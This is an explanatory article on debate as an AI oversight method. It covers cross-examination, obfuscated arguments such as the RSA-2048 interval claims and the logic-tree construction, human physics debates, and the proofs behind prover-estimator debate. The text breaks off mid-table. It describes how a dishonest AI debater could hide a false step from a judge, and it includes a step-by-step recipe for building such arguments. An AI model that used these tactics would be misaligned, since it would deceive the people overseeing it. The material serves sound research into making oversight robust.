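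Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler version, in which the teammate replaces the saved copy and answers all questions about the earlier statement. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes. But a teammate is a different person and may misunderstand the notes, so a contradiction could result from poor notes as well as from dishonesty. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but did not give win rates with and without it.

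### Copies that are consistent but wrong, or do not know

Suppose Alice's copy always answers that the bridge can carry 70 tonnes and that normal loads are at most 60 tonnes. Her report is now consistent and supports its conclusion, but the bridge can carry only 40 tonnes. Asking the copy more questions will not reveal this. Bob has to know the true limit or be able to find it, for instance in the engineers' records. If both debaters are copies of one model that has learned the wrong figure, he may not think to check.

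The proof for saved copies assumes that Bob can predict what Alice's copies will say, because both debaters come from the same model. A reader objected that even identical models might not know everything about each other, since each could focus on its own side of the case. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their training, like two outputs of one network. Without an arrangement like this, Bob would have to ask the copies about a huge number of details to find the false one.

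Training could also be unstable. A dishonest debater needs its copies to give the same answers without its opponent predicting them, but the opponent is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, with all four players copies of each other. Teammates lose if they play different moves, and they cannot coordinate in secret. Barnes and colleagues thought this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither team would want to change. Prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol, dropped counterarguments. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists how to bring them back, and perhaps cross-examination too, as an open problem.

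Honest copies can contradict each other too. If an honest copy misreads a question one time in twenty, an opponent who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The rules let the opponent show the judge only the wrong answers, but the judge would need to see how often the copy gave each answer.

An honest copy may also not know the answer. Suppose Bob is sure that one of two claims in Alice's argument is false, but does not know which. If the judge asks two of his copies about one claim each, both can honestly say 50%. Treated as independent, these answers imply a 25% chance that both claims are true, which Bob knows is impossible. Barnes and Christiano therefore let a debater answer on the assumption that the opponent's earlier claims are true. Bob can then give the first claim a 50% chance of being true, and the second a 0% chance if the first is true.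 This lets him state exactly what he knows, but he still cannot tell the judge which claim is false.

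## Why a fully fixed argument can still hide its false step

Alice had not changed either of her two claims, but Bob still could not tell the judge which one was false. Binding stops Alice from changing a claim after she hears the challenge, but someone still has to find the error, which can be hard even when every claim is visible.

### A false claim about factors

We can know that a number has factors without knowing what they are. By a theorem of Fermat's, if N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime. A computer can find this remainder with a couple of dozen multiplications, but the calculation doesn't reveal the factors.

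Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it had factors, at least one would be no larger than 89, because 90² is already more than 8,051. She divides the numbers from 2 to 89 into eight intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor:

2–12, 13–23, 24–34, 35–45, 46–56, 57–67, 68–78, 79–89

Before Bob speaks, she publishes the Merkle root of all eight claims. Bob knows from the remainder that one of them must be false, but not which one. He has to start dividing, and in the last interval he finds the divisor 83 (83 × 97 = 8,051).

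Bob cannot do this for RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that was published as a challenge to codebreakers. Fermat's test takes about 2,000 squarings, which a laptop does in well under a second, so both debaters know that the number has factors. Alice splits the range up to its square root into 1,048,576 intervals, claims that each is free of factors, and commits to all the claims with one root. Exactly one claim is false, but Alice cannot tell which and does not need to. Bob learns nothing new from the root, because he already knew that Alice's answer for every interval was "no factor". If he could always say which part of a range held the factor, he could find it by halving the range about 1,024 times. A reliable way to locate Alice's error would therefore be a way to factor RSA-2048.

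*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the version in which Alice claims that each of many intervals contains no prime factor. If the intervals cover all the numbers up to N, at most two of these claims are false, and Bob may have to check every interval. Barnes and Christiano had used just two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Alice picks X so that a factor seems equally likely to be on either side.

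### What the honest server has that Bob lacks

In bisection, the honest server finds the divergence by comparing the cheating server's states with its own. Bob has no answers of his own to compare with Alice's. He knows that at least one of her million answers is wrong, but he cannot work out the right answer for any one interval from that.

He would have such a list if the dispute were about a trial-division program, which divides N by 2, 3, 4 and so on and records the first factor it finds. For 8,051 the program needs at most 88 divisions. The honest server's state contains the factor 83 once the program has divided by 83, but the cheat's state never contains it. Seven rounds of halving lead to that division, which the referee repeats.

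For RSA-2048, the search would still take only about 1,024 rounds, but the honest server would first have to run the program until it reached the factor. At a billion billion divisions a second, that would take more than 10^280 years. Faster factoring methods exist, but the number was chosen to be too large for them as well. Bisection reduces the referee's work in a dispute, but it works only if an honest party has the computing power to run the program.

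In refereed delegation, the client chooses the program. To find out whether RSA-2048 is prime, the client could choose Fermat's test, which any server can run, and the honest server would win. In a debate, Alice chooses how to break the question down, and she has replaced a quick test with an infeasible search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a dishonest debater can decompose an easy problem into intractable subproblems.

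### The same trick in logic

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction that needs no number theory. Write X ⇒ Y for "X implies Y", which in formal logic is false only when X is true and Y is false. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

If both were true, F would be true. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false: the second if A is true, and the first if A is false. She then picks two more such statements, B and C, and splits each claim again:

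- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The false claim depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| A | B | C | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | (2.1) |
| True | Either | False | (2.2) |
| False | True | Either | (1.1) |
| False | False | Either | (1.2) |

In the first row, A is true and F is false, so A ⇒ F is false. C is true, so (2.1) has a true premise and a false conclusion, which makes it false. (2.2) is true because its premise, (2.1), is false. Both claims under (1) have A as their conclusion, so they are true as well. If A, B and C are independent, each of the four claims has a one-in-four chance of being the false one.

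The odd form of the second split keeps Alice from adding false claims. If she had defended A with the simpler pair B and B ⇒ A, then whenever A was true and B false, she would have introduced a false claim where there had been none. With her form, a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim into one true and one false. So however many times she splits a false claim, only one of the final claims is false.

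At 20 levels there are 1,048,576 claims at the bottom, so a random check has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the false one. A thousand checks would find it in about one debate in a thousand. These odds would stay the same if Alice chose all her statements in advance and committed to the whole tree, because she was never adapting her answers to Bob's questions.

### Obfuscated arguments

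Both examples are obfuscated arguments. In each, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong and a few false steps are enough to make the argument fail, but the argument is too large for anyone to find those steps by naive searching. Barnes and Christiano also require that a debater who makes an honest argument of the same size be unable to convince the judge that the opponent should be expected to show a flaw if there was one.

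A dishonest Bob can claim that a sound argument contains an error but that he can't tell where. If Alice could show that he ought to be able to find it, the judge could dismiss the complaint. Otherwise, whether the argument is sound or obfuscated, the judge hears one debater say it can be trusted and the other say it probably has a flaw. Checking a step rarely helps the judge tell which kind of argument it is, because every step of a sound argument is correct and so is almost every step of an obfuscated one.

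*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could give the wrong result. Expanding the entire debate would expose the error, but the debaters lack the computing power to do it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the opponent can do no better than guess at random.

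The prime-counting debate can fail in the same way if the debaters can only estimate. In an example by Barnes and colleagues, they can count exactly in short intervals but have only a rough rule for long ones. Suppose both know that the total for a long range is 1,000, and Alice claims 1,008. Her rule gives 497 for the first half and 505 for the second, 6 short of her claim in total, so she adds 3 to each and claims 500 and 508. The true figures might be 499 and 501, but Bob has only the same rough rule, so he has to guess which half to challenge. On average, each guess leaves about half of the remaining error in the interval he picks. After 20 rounds, the expected error falls from 8 to 8/2^20, or about 1 in 131,000. By the time the interval is short enough to count, Alice's figure for it is probably right.

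Barnes gave Filan an example of an honest argument with the same weakness. A model may trust a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend it in a debate, Alice would have to say how well it worked on each half of the training data, and Bob would challenge one of the figures. But neither debater is likely to remember these figures, because an efficient learner keeps the rule and discards the record of each case.

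The rules of the debate can even work against Bob here. To stop debaters from dragging things out, Barnes and Christiano deducted a small part of the score each time a debater chose which claim to pursue. A debater who knows where the flaw is recovers these points on reaching it. Barnes told Filan that the method relies on the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is, since a judge choosing alone would just be guessing. Against an obfuscated argument, Bob also has to guess, and he loses points each time he does.

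### How many checks are needed

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far a better judge or a more helpful Bob could reduce the number of checks. In the proof, the judge has the complete tree of claims and an honest Bob to help, and can question Alice without limit. The proof assumes that Bob and the judge can learn whether a claim at the bottom is true only by asking for a human judgement on it, and that the claims at the bottom are all different questions.

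Their limit depends on a number ρ, which measures how easily errors in the subclaims can overturn a claim while escaping random checks. If a claim needs all q of its subclaims, and Alice says all are true, ρ is q. If every split in a tree with d levels has a value of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d human judgements. If each claim needs both of its subclaims and the tree has 20 levels, ρ^d is again 1,048,576, and being right 90% of the time takes at least 839,000 judgements. Seeing the whole tree in advance does not reduce this number.

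If the whole argument is written out, Bob names one step and the judge checks only that step. But as Li and colleagues point out, the procedure still takes time proportional to the size of the whole tree, because Bob has to go through it to find the step he names. Barnes and Christiano had similarly concluded that if there is enough computing power to check that many steps, the debaters may as well write out their complete arguments and let a model trained to imitate a human judge check them.

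### The physics debates of 2020

Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem while running debates between people. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. Barnes and colleagues wanted puzzles that the debaters could reliably solve, that smart and attentive judges often got wrong, and that had no single decisive argument. They aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading.

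Many of the people recruited as judges through Positly, an online platform, were inattentive or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano therefore set a short test and accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate puzzles would still be hard for them. The debaters were team members and contractors.

In an early case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure the distances had to be equal without friction, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could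 not point to the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano later worked out a general recipe for such arguments:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that it is substantial enough to support your answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer, then treat each of these claims in the same way.

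This is the logic construction in ordinary language. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has a stock of false statements that imply almost any conclusion.

They built trees of this kind for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They found no easier way to locate the flaws than looking at every claim, and they could not tell which half was wrong at the early splits. As far as they could tell, the recipe worked for every physics question they were studying.

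The honest trees were hard for a judge to accept with confidence. In two partial trees, the largest disagreement over a bottom-level claim was about 100% versus 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. Small doubts add up over a long argument.

The evidence for this is mainly example trees and transcripts. When a reader asked whether the team had asked other experts to find the flaw in the ball-on-a-string argument, Barnes answered, "Not systematically". She told Filan in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had made up a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them", and concluded that a debater could get good at this with practice. The tactic's value was less clear in free-text debates, because a dishonest debater could already evade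 questions or twist the other side's words.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues later wrote that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, and suggested that training might tend towards it in some settings. The Bernoulli debate gives some support for this, but in it one person argued against herself, and people who already understood the problem built the later trees on purpose. Barnes thought the strategy might suit AI systems better than people, so the human debates could understate the risk as easily as overstate it.

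### Would such an argument look suspicious?

The factoring argument looks suspicious, and Barnes and Christiano did not expect it to fool anyone. The honest side can answer it with a proof, short enough to check, that the primality test works. A judge can learn that it is fair to expect Alice to find an error she claims is in the proof, but not to expect Bob to find the factor.

The physics arguments are harder to dismiss. An obfuscated argument is long, depends on many claims, and does not follow the debater's own reasoning. The honest arguments were also long and depended on many claims, and an honest argument may not follow the debater's own reasoning either. Mathematicians have believed wrong proofs for years. An expert who suspects something is wrong still has to convince the judge. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might notice that someone had avoided a simpler argument from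 energy, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* thought that obfuscation might be possible only in special circumstances, because the dishonest side has to spread its error thinly over many claims without contradicting itself, which could often be difficult. The reply was that weak forms of obfuscation are common. When the task is to find the best of something, Alice may know that more work would turn up a better answer, but then Bob can win if he gets more time. With factoring, more time doesn't help Bob until he finds a factor.

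Bob could also ask for a separate debate about whether the flaw in Alice's argument ought to be findable. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that Bob's reasons might be impossible to defend in a debate. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach to a problem gets messy and another stays clean, but that feeling comes from having solved many problems that the judge hasn't.

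*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a test that does not depend on such feelings. Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen, so he knows the factors, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy says no when one of his primes is in that interval, he can move the debate to that question and win. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so if Bob's number looks like the disputed one, the copy cannot take more care with one than with the other.

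This works only if Bob can make problems whose answers he alone knows, and if Alice cannot tell them from the real ones. Bob can't always make such problems. In a proof-of-work puzzle, the solver is given a random string and must find a second string such that the hash of the two together meets a rare condition, such as beginning with many zeros. To make an example with a known answer, Bob would have to do the search himself. But if the task is to find an input with a given hash, he can choose the input first and hash it.

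A reader objected that, even with factoring, the copy could just say "I don't know". That answer would count against Alice only if Bob's problem was about as hard as hers, and the reply conceded that nobody had found a useful way to make this condition precise. For the iceberg debates, Bob would have to invent physics arguments that looked just like Alice's but had flaws known only to him.

Another approach is to forbid arguments that a single error can overturn. Li and colleagues imagine an AI system that defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do but fewer than half actually do, at least 17 of her claims must be false. Even if Bob has no idea which ones, ten random checks will find a false claim about 95% of the time. If she says that only 50 do, one false claim is enough to overturn the majority, and ten checks may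 find it only 20% of the time.

In their protocol, Bob calculates ρ for each of Alice's splits, and she loses immediately if it exceeds a fixed limit. The value of ρ is about 4 for the 66 papers and 50 for the 50 papers. With a limit of 4, Alice would also lose if she honestly supported a claim with 50 subclaims that all had to be true. She could stay within the limit by grouping them in fours over three levels, but that would not make a single false subclaim any easier to find.

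## Prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent assigns probabilities to subclaims

Bob knows that exactly one of Alice's 1,048,576 claims about RSA-2048 is false, but not which one, so he can honestly say that each has about a one-in-a-million chance of being false. This knowledge barely helps him if the rules require him to name the false claim, but he can win with it in prover-estimator debate, where he only states probabilities and Alice has to show that one of them is wrong.

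### Scoring debaters on their probabilities

Barnes and Christiano already had both debaters state probabilities in 2020, but training debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to exaggerate. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. Whenever the claim turns out to be true, the dishonest debater's answer looks better, so that debater wins 98 times in 100.

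Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters with a proper scoring rule, under which a debater's expected score is highest when she states her real belief. The score measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probability over the other's. One can calculate it in bits, as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

| Outcome | How often | Honest debater's score against the dishonest one |
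|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 98% | log₂(0.98 / 0.9999) = −0.03 |
| Claim false | 2% | log₂(0.02 / 0.0001) = +7.64 |

The honest debater usually loses a little and occasionally gains a lot, for an average gain of about 0.12 bits per claim.

The 2020 rules also made each answer conditional on the opponent's earlier ones, which works for lists of more than two claims. Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and Bob has no idea which. He gives the first a 9/10 chance of being true. If the first is true, the false claim is among the other nine, so he gives the second 8/9. He continues with 7/8, 6/7 and so on, down to 1/2 for the ninth claim and 0 for the tenth. These probabilities multiply to 0, which is correct because the ten claims cannot all be true. If he instead estimated each claim separately at 9/10, the product would be about 0.35.

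A proper scoring rule still gives Bob very little advantage against an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice says that each of her 1,048,576 claims has a one-in-a-billion chance of being false, while Bob says one in 1,048,576. If the judge checks a random claim, Bob's average advantage is about 0.000008 bits. He gains only in the one debate in a million that reaches the false claim, and loses slightly in all the others. The rule rewards the right debater on average, but it would take around a million debates to detect that advantage in training.

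### The protocol round by round

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate in June 2025. In July 2026 they released a corrected version with three new co-authors, who had found and fixed an error in the main theorem.

In the corrected version, Alice first answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw that neither debater controls then comes up "yes" with the probability Bob stated. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns a small opening prize.

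The debate then goes through d rounds of splitting, numbered from d down to 1. In each round, the debaters discuss one claim, to which Bob has already assigned a probability p.

1. Alice says whether p is too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1).
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution, which is a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. For ten subclaims there are 1,024 combinations.
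4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities. A fixed rule then works out whether the claim would be true if those answers were right.
5. Alice receives a reward, which may be negative, and Bob receives its opposite.
6. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round. Bob's probability for it becomes the new p.

Write a for Alice's verdict of +1, 0 or −1, and m for the result of the fixed rule, which is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Alice's reward in round k is

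(1/ρ^k) · a · (m − p).

The number ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in the subclaims. Because the round numbers count down, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round.

Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 0.6. Alice says this is too low and offers three subclaims, any two of which would establish the claim. Bob gives each subclaim a 0.9 chance of being true, independently of the others. At least two of them are then true, making m equal to 1, with probability 0.972. Alice's expected reward is 0.972 − 0.6 = 0.372 times the stake. She earns it by showing that Bob's estimates are inconsistent, so nobody has to find out whether the claim is true.

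In round 0, after the last split, the judge checks the claim that Alice picked. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence. Like a saved copy under cross-examination, this copy cannot tailor the evidence to the challenge. The judge's verdict on the claim replaces m in the formula, with a stake of 1.

Alice, not Bob, chooses which subclaim to pursue, and she must say whether his probability for it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

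### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that would establish it if all were true. Both debaters know that exactly one subclaim is false, but neither has any idea which.

Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0, so the opening draw never matches Alice's answer and she gets no prize. For the subclaims, he puts probability 1/10 on each of the ten combinations with exactly one false subclaim. Any combination drawn makes the main claim false, which agrees with his 0, so Alice earns nothing in this round whichever direction she chooses.

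Alice then picks a subclaim. Its marginal probability, the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations in which it is true, is 0.9 here. If the judge can check the subclaim directly, Alice can say that 0.9 is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she earns 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If she says that 0.9 is too high, the gains and losses swap and the average is again 0.

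Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this case to explain why obfuscation gains Alice so little. If she splits the chosen subclaim into ten in the same way, each new subclaim has a 1/100 chance of having the error under it. Bob assigns each one a 0.99 probability of being true, so he is usually off by only 0.01.

Bob could not do this with ten independent estimates. If he gave each subclaim 0.9, his estimates would imply a 0.35 probability that all ten are true, although he had given the main claim 0. Alice would say 0 was too low and earn 0.35 times the stake for a false claim. He could remove almost all of this contradiction by giving each subclaim 0.5, but then Alice could pick any of them and say 0.5 was too low. Since nine in ten are true, she would earn 0.4 times the next stake on average.

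*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarises the 2025 version as one in which Bob gave each subclaim a probability conditional on whether the earlier ones were true. The number Alice disputed therefore depended on the answers already drawn. For the tenth subclaim, it would have been 0 if the first nine had been drawn as true, and 1 if any of them had been drawn as false. In the corrected version, the tenth subclaim goes forward with an assigned probability of 0.9 whatever the draw.

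### Stability

Honest arguments can also lose under this protocol. Alice might have ten true subclaims that neither the judge nor a dishonest Bob has checked, and Bob might claim one is false. To prove that an honest Alice can always win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require her argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can change the main claim's probability only slightly.

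Suppose that every marginal probability is within ε of the truth, which is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. The split is ρ-stable if the main claim then comes out wrong with probability at most ρ · ε. This must hold for every ε and every way the errors might depend on each other.

Take a claim with three true subclaims, any two of which are enough to establish it. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most 0.1, the expected number of subclaims that his draw makes false is at most 0.3. The draw overturns the claim only if it makes at least two of them false, so the probability of this is at most 0.15, and the split is 1.5-stable.

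Suppose a claim is true only if all 20 of its subclaims are, and Bob gives each true subclaim a probability of 0.95. If his errors are independent, the claim comes out true with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. If he instead makes exactly one random subclaim false in every draw, each marginal is still 0.95, but the claim never comes out true. The split therefore has a ρ of 20, which is as unstable as a split into 20 subclaims can be. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes pointed out that the 2025 definition had already excluded arguments in which errors add up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

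These are the same values of ρ that Li and colleagues use in their limit on the number of checks, such as about 4 for the majority supported by 66 of 99 papers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that their definition matches fractional block sensitivity, a known quantity in the study of yes-or-no functions. It measures how many ways there are to flip a function's output by changing its inputs, when the ways may share inputs but no input may be used more than once in total.

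Requiring stability also leaves out the most obvious way to split a computation, which is to halve its transcript. The transcript is correct if both halves are correct, so each split needs both subclaims to be true, and ρ is 2. For a program with a million steps, this takes 20 rounds of splitting, and the opening prize is 1/2^21, less than one two-millionth.

### How an honest Alice wins

The completeness theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), even against a Bob with unlimited computing power, if two conditions hold for the question. Her argument must be ρ-stable at every claim the debate might reach, and she must be able to answer the main question and every subclaim correctly.

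Irving explained in a comment why stability alone is not enough. Rewriting a problem in a highly redundant algebraic form would supply plenty of evidence for the answer and make the argument stable, but it would be useless if Alice could not answer the new subclaims.

An honest Alice says "too low" when the claim is true and "too high" when it is false, and she always picks the subclaim on which Bob's marginal probability is furthest from the truth. Suppose ρ is 4, there are three rounds of splitting, and the right answer is "yes". Bob assigns "yes" a probability of 0, so Alice loses the opening prize of 1/256.

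In round 3, Bob has to decide whether to tell the truth about the subclaims. If he does, the main claim comes out true and the 0 he assigned it is off by 1, so Alice earns the full stake of 1/64. To stay consistent with his 0, he must give a distribution that makes the main claim false every time. Stability then requires him to be off by at least 1/4 on some subclaim, and Alice picks that one.

He has the same choice in round 2, but his error is now 1/4. If he tells the truth, Alice earns 1/4 of the stake, which has risen to 1/16. To stay consistent again, he must be off by at least 1/16 on some new subclaim. The table gives Alice's reward for each point at which he can stop lying:

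| When Bob's lie ends | His error on the claim | Stake | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 3 | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Round 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Round 1 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Round 0, when the judge decides | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |

An honest Bob would have assigned the right answer a probability of 1 and lost only the opening prize of 1/256 to Alice. By lying, he loses four times as much. In every round, the stakes have to grow by a factor of ρ because Bob can reduce his error by that factor.

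The general proof is a short sum. Let e(k) be Bob's error on the claim that round k discusses. Alice earns (1 − e(d))/ρ^(d+1) from the opening draw and e(0) from the judge. In a round with k from 1 to d, stability limits how often Bob's draw can make the claim come out wrong to ρ · e(k−1), so she earns at least

(1/ρ^k) · (e(k) − ρ · e(k−1)) = e(k)/ρ^k − e(k−1)/ρ^(k−1).

When one adds up all the rounds, each error except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. The rounds of splitting together give e(d)/ρ^d − e(0), and the judge's check restores e(0). Alice's total is at least

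1/ρ^(d+1) + e(d) · (1/ρ^d − 1/ρ^(d+1)).

The second part is never negative when ρ is at least 1, so Bob does best by making e(d) zero, which means telling the truth about the main question.

### Why a dishonest Alice earns little

Soundness is the guarantee against a dishonest Alice. For every strategy she might use, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average payoff to

P/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can reduce by using more computing power. This guarantee does not require stability. It also does not require either debater to be able to answer Alice's subclaims.

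Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but whoever wrote it may not know where they are. Bob cannot name a bad line, but he can give low probabilities to Alice's claims about the code, and she cannot reliably tell which of his numbers is wrong.

The proof relies on Bob finding probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. In the ten-subclaim example, Bob assigns each subclaim a probability of 0.9, although each is either true or false. If Alice has no idea which is false, she cannot, on average, distinguish answers drawn from Bob's distribution from the true ones.

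Suppose Alice has a hunch that picks out the false subclaim 30% of the time. If Bob gives every subclaim a probability of 0.9, she says that this is too high for the one she suspects. That subclaim is true only 70% of the time, so she earns 0.2 times the stake on average. But Bob is allowed to query Alice's strategy, so he can find out which subclaim she suspects. He lowers his probability for that one to 0.7 and raises the other nine to about 0.92, and her hunch no longer earns her anything. If she knew exactly which subclaim was false, Bob could find that out in the same way and give it a probability of 0.

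Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob by repeating this kind of correction:

1. Start by giving all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that separates Bob's draws from the true answers by at least a small amount δ on average.
3. If there is one, shift Bob's probabilities in the direction that reduces the difference, and repeat.
4. If there is none, stop.

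This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for reducing errors when an adversary may choose each new error. Known results show that the method makes at most 9 · 2^q/δ² corrections, which is 720,000 for q = 3 subclaims and δ = 0.01.

Once no such test is left, Alice earns less than 2δ per round on average. Her reward can itself serve as a test, so replacing Bob's draw with the true answers changes it by less than δ. With the true answers, m is the truth about the claim, and her reward depends on how well her verdict predicts Bob's error in p. That error comes from the previous round, where she also had no test that could detect it, so her reward with the true answers is also below δ. Her only other reward is the opening prize, which she wins about as often as she gives the right answer.

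The procedure proves that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody can run it. Measuring whether a test separates Bob's draws from the truth requires the true answers to the subclaims, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that getting them would take exponential computing power. They can bound the size of the final Bob only because he is a record of a limited number of corrections. In practice, training would have to find him, or something like him, by other means.

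### Putting the two guarantees together

An honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), while an Alice who is often wrong earns less. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/256. An Alice who answers only 60% of questions correctly can earn at most 0.6/256 + η, which is less than 1/256 as long as η is below 0.4/256, or about 0.0016.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the result for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds to it. Alice leads here, because the procedure for constructing Bob needs a fixed Alice to work from. In any such equilibrium, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided that:

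- her argument is stable on all but a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions,
- she can answer every subclaim on all but the same share,
- neither player could gain ε/ρ^(d+1) or more by changing strategy.

The 5ε is the sum of the possible losses. An honest Alice can lose up to 2ε, measured in units of the opening prize, on questions where the first two conditions fail. Bob's margin η accounts for another ε. Since neither player has to respond perfectly, the last condition can add as much as 2ε.

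For ε = 0.01, Alice would be right more than 95% of the time. But with ρ = 4 and three rounds, this requires that her argument be unstable on at most one question in 25,600 and that she lack the answers on at most one in 25,600. The conditions are this strict because the stake in round 0 is 256 times the opening prize, so a few large losses could cancel everything she earns by being honest.

If Alice knows the right answer but has no stable argument for it, the protocol rejects her answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer this outcome because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. Alice needs only one stable argument, and training should push her towards it because unstable arguments lose on average. Her average payoff would also show whether training had worked, since it would stay below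 a known level if she could not find stable arguments she knew to be true.

### Majority voting over independent evidence

The 2025 version also included a way to produce stable arguments. If enough independent evidence supports the claims that people can judge, one can replace each one with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. John von Neumann had used the same idea to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

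In the earlier example of a claim that needs 20 subclaims, suppose each subclaim has nine pieces of evidence, and each piece is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of the nine is then wrong only about once in 30,000 cases. All 20 majorities are right about 99.93% of the time, compared with 36% for the 20 subclaims alone. When an argument has several levels, the number of votes needed is multiplied at each level. With five votes at each of three levels, every original claim at the bottom needs 125 independent pieces of evidence.

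The extra evidence helped under the 2025 definition because Bob's error on each subclaim had to stay below ε regardless of the earlier answers, so he could not make many pieces of evidence fail together. The corrected definition limits only the marginal probabilities, so the extra evidence no longer helps. Bob can pick one of the 20 subclaims at random and make five of its nine pieces of evidence false. Each piece is then wrong with probability 1/20 × 5/9, or about 2.8%, but the main claim is false every time. This makes ρ at least 36, which is worse than with the 20 subclaims alone. The corrected paper no longer includes the result about independent evidence among its theorems.

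Independence was already hard to establish. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell whether they are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed post by a writer new to the field, works through what happens when they are not. If nine software tests all rely on the same faulty configuration file, they fail together, so if each is wrong 5% of the time, the majority is too, and adding more tests of the same kind would not reduce that rate. The post also calculates that if every pair of pieces of evidence has a correlation of 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces.

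Majority votes can still be stable under the corrected definition when the main claim is about a majority, or when several separate subclaims support the main claim and a few of them could be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be a small constant in fields that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, such as empirical science and law. They suggest treating mathematics separately, because a proof can fail at a single step. Debaters could write mathematical subclaims as proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

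### The size of Bob

The theorem bounds the number of operations Bob needs, each of which may query Alice's strategy, by

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²),

where n is the length of the question. The exponential factor comes mostly from Bob having to handle 2^q possible combinations of answers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. But stable arguments often get their stability from having many subclaims. The following table compares four kinds of split in a debate with 20 rounds:

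| Kind of split | q | ρ | ρ^20 | Claims at the bottom (q^20) | q · 2^(3q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 subclaims needed | 2 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 128 |
| Majority of 3, all true | 3 | 1.5 | 3,325 | 3.5 billion | 1,536 |
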